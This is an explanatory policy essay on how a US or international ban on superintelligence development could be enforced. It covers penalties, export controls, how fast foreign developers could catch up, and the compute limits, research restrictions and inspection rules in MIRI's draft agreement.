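Being banned from the industry would worry researchers more than a fine on their employer. An agency could impose a ban in a civil case, which requires a lower standard of proof than a criminal case. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research their proposal would restrict. Losing a few hundred of them would slow an illegal project, though some might then take their skills abroad.

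Dissolving a company is the punishment its investors would fear most, because they would lose everything, and the threat might lead them to watch the managers more closely. It is also very hard to reverse. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm had to stop auditing public companies. Three years later the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had lost nearly all its staff and clients. Prosecutors would hesitate to dissolve a company whose models ran in hospitals and banks.

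Dissolution also leaves behind chips and models that a rival could buy. The Sanders–Casar bill would address this by allowing forfeiture of assets and intellectual property connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide. It also reports that the new department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

Destroying the model takes away what the developer gained by breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission did this on a small scale in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures. The government could order destruction without proving anyone's state of mind, so it could act even if a criminal trial was years away. But the order fails if the developer hides even one copy, and its engineers would still know how to train the model again. Destruction is the best immediate response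 to a dangerous system, but it won't deter a company that expects to keep its staff and chips.

### Whether the work would move abroad

A developer might respond by leaving the country, but American law can still apply abroad to some extent. The atomic weapons offence applies "inside or outside of the United States" and covers American nationals who commit it abroad. An AI ban could likewise cover American citizens and companies wherever they train AI systems, so an American company would not avoid the ban by renting chips in Abu Dhabi.

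The government could also block the transfer of models and equipment. Senator Hawley's *Decoupling Americas Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025) would ban exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China, with criminal penalties for wilful violations. Existing powers may be enough. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists export regulations and emergency economic powers among the most promising existing powers for regulating frontier AI. These measures would not stop Chinese companies from doing their own research in China.

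The main argument that a national ban only moves the work abroad is that developers elsewhere could soon catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused as well, the next closest developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and an American court can't recall model files that people around the world have already copied.

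The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which is more reassuring than four months but still shorter than most criminal trials.

These lags measure how long others take to reach a level that American companies have already reached, not how fast they would go beyond it if those companies stopped. Followers can copy methods that the leaders have shown to work, and some train on answers from the leaders' models, so a ban might slow the followers too.

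Suppose a dangerous system is two years away at the current American pace, and Chinese companies are six months behind. If the United States stops, the Chinese companies catch up in six months, and their own pace then determines when the system arrives.

| Pace abroad after catching up | Time until the dangerous system | Delay due to the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the American pace | 2.5 years | 6 months |
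| Half the American pace | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| A quarter of the American pace | 8.5 years | 6.5 years |

People who think a national ban could work for some years expect something like the lower rows. Few companies can train frontier models, and they depend on a handful of firms that make advanced chips and chip-making equipment. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement by Scher and colleagues also lists high-bandwidth memory, a chip component, as a bottleneck. About 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI had catalogued by March 2025 was in the United States, and about 15% was in China. If export controls preserved that gap, Chinese developers would have to advance with far fewer chips than their American rivals had used.

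But Chinese developers have built strong models with less computing power. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model from January 2026, an index score of 148. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as much, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

A national ban would therefore probably delay dangerous systems by more than six months, but the length of the delay depends at least as much on export controls as on prison sentences. Those controls can change quickly, as they did in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. If Congress wants a ban to last several years, it should put the chip limits in the same statute so that a president can't relax them alone.

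### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, published its draft of an international ban in November 2025. Scher and his co-authors, who work there, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would work roughly like this:

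- Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and inspectors could pause them.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility.
- A technical body would track chips and run inspections under a council that initially consisted of the two countries.
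- Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, in the last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

The 16-chip limit is low because a patient developer can do a lot with a small cluster. If each chip averages 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 chips need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after three years the same cluster could get a result that now takes 10²⁴ operations in about ten weeks.

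The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues say that this is normally a bad idea but that compute limits fail without it. The restrictions would cover training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train a model across scattered clusters. Some of this research would be illegal, and some would be allowed under supervision. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses would stay legal. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

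Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, taking reports from whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. This test would only catch people who use what they discover. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A mathematician can find a better training method on paper, and a law against sharing it would face a serious First Amendment challenge in the United States.

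The agreement's voting rules are another weakness. According to MIRI, the council approves surprise inspections, and its decisions must be unanimous. While China and the United States are the only two members, either could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. Each country would then have to rely on its own spies, which it is expected to do under the draft anyway. A country could also withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to cooperate with efforts to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

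### How far governments are from an agreement

The US government currently opposes any slowdown in AI development. Common Dreams reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he was "not going to stifle growth" of AI. He also ordered government documents to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which would make it awkward to discuss a treaty against superintelligence.

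The United States and China are at least talking about AI. Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". MIRI expects countries to build up to its agreement in stages, with secure communication between senior officials in an early stage and limits on training later, after both sides have begun to disclose what their most powerful systems can do.

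The United States and China can each act without waiting for a treaty. *Keep the Future Human* argues that each must decide for its own reasons not to build superintelligence, and that an agreement would then assure each that the other was not cheating. On that view, an American ban is a useful first step, because China has little reason to discuss limits with a country that promises to encourage the technology. The United States would risk giving up its lead before getting anything in return. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping export controls in place until China adopted similar limits and allowed inspections.
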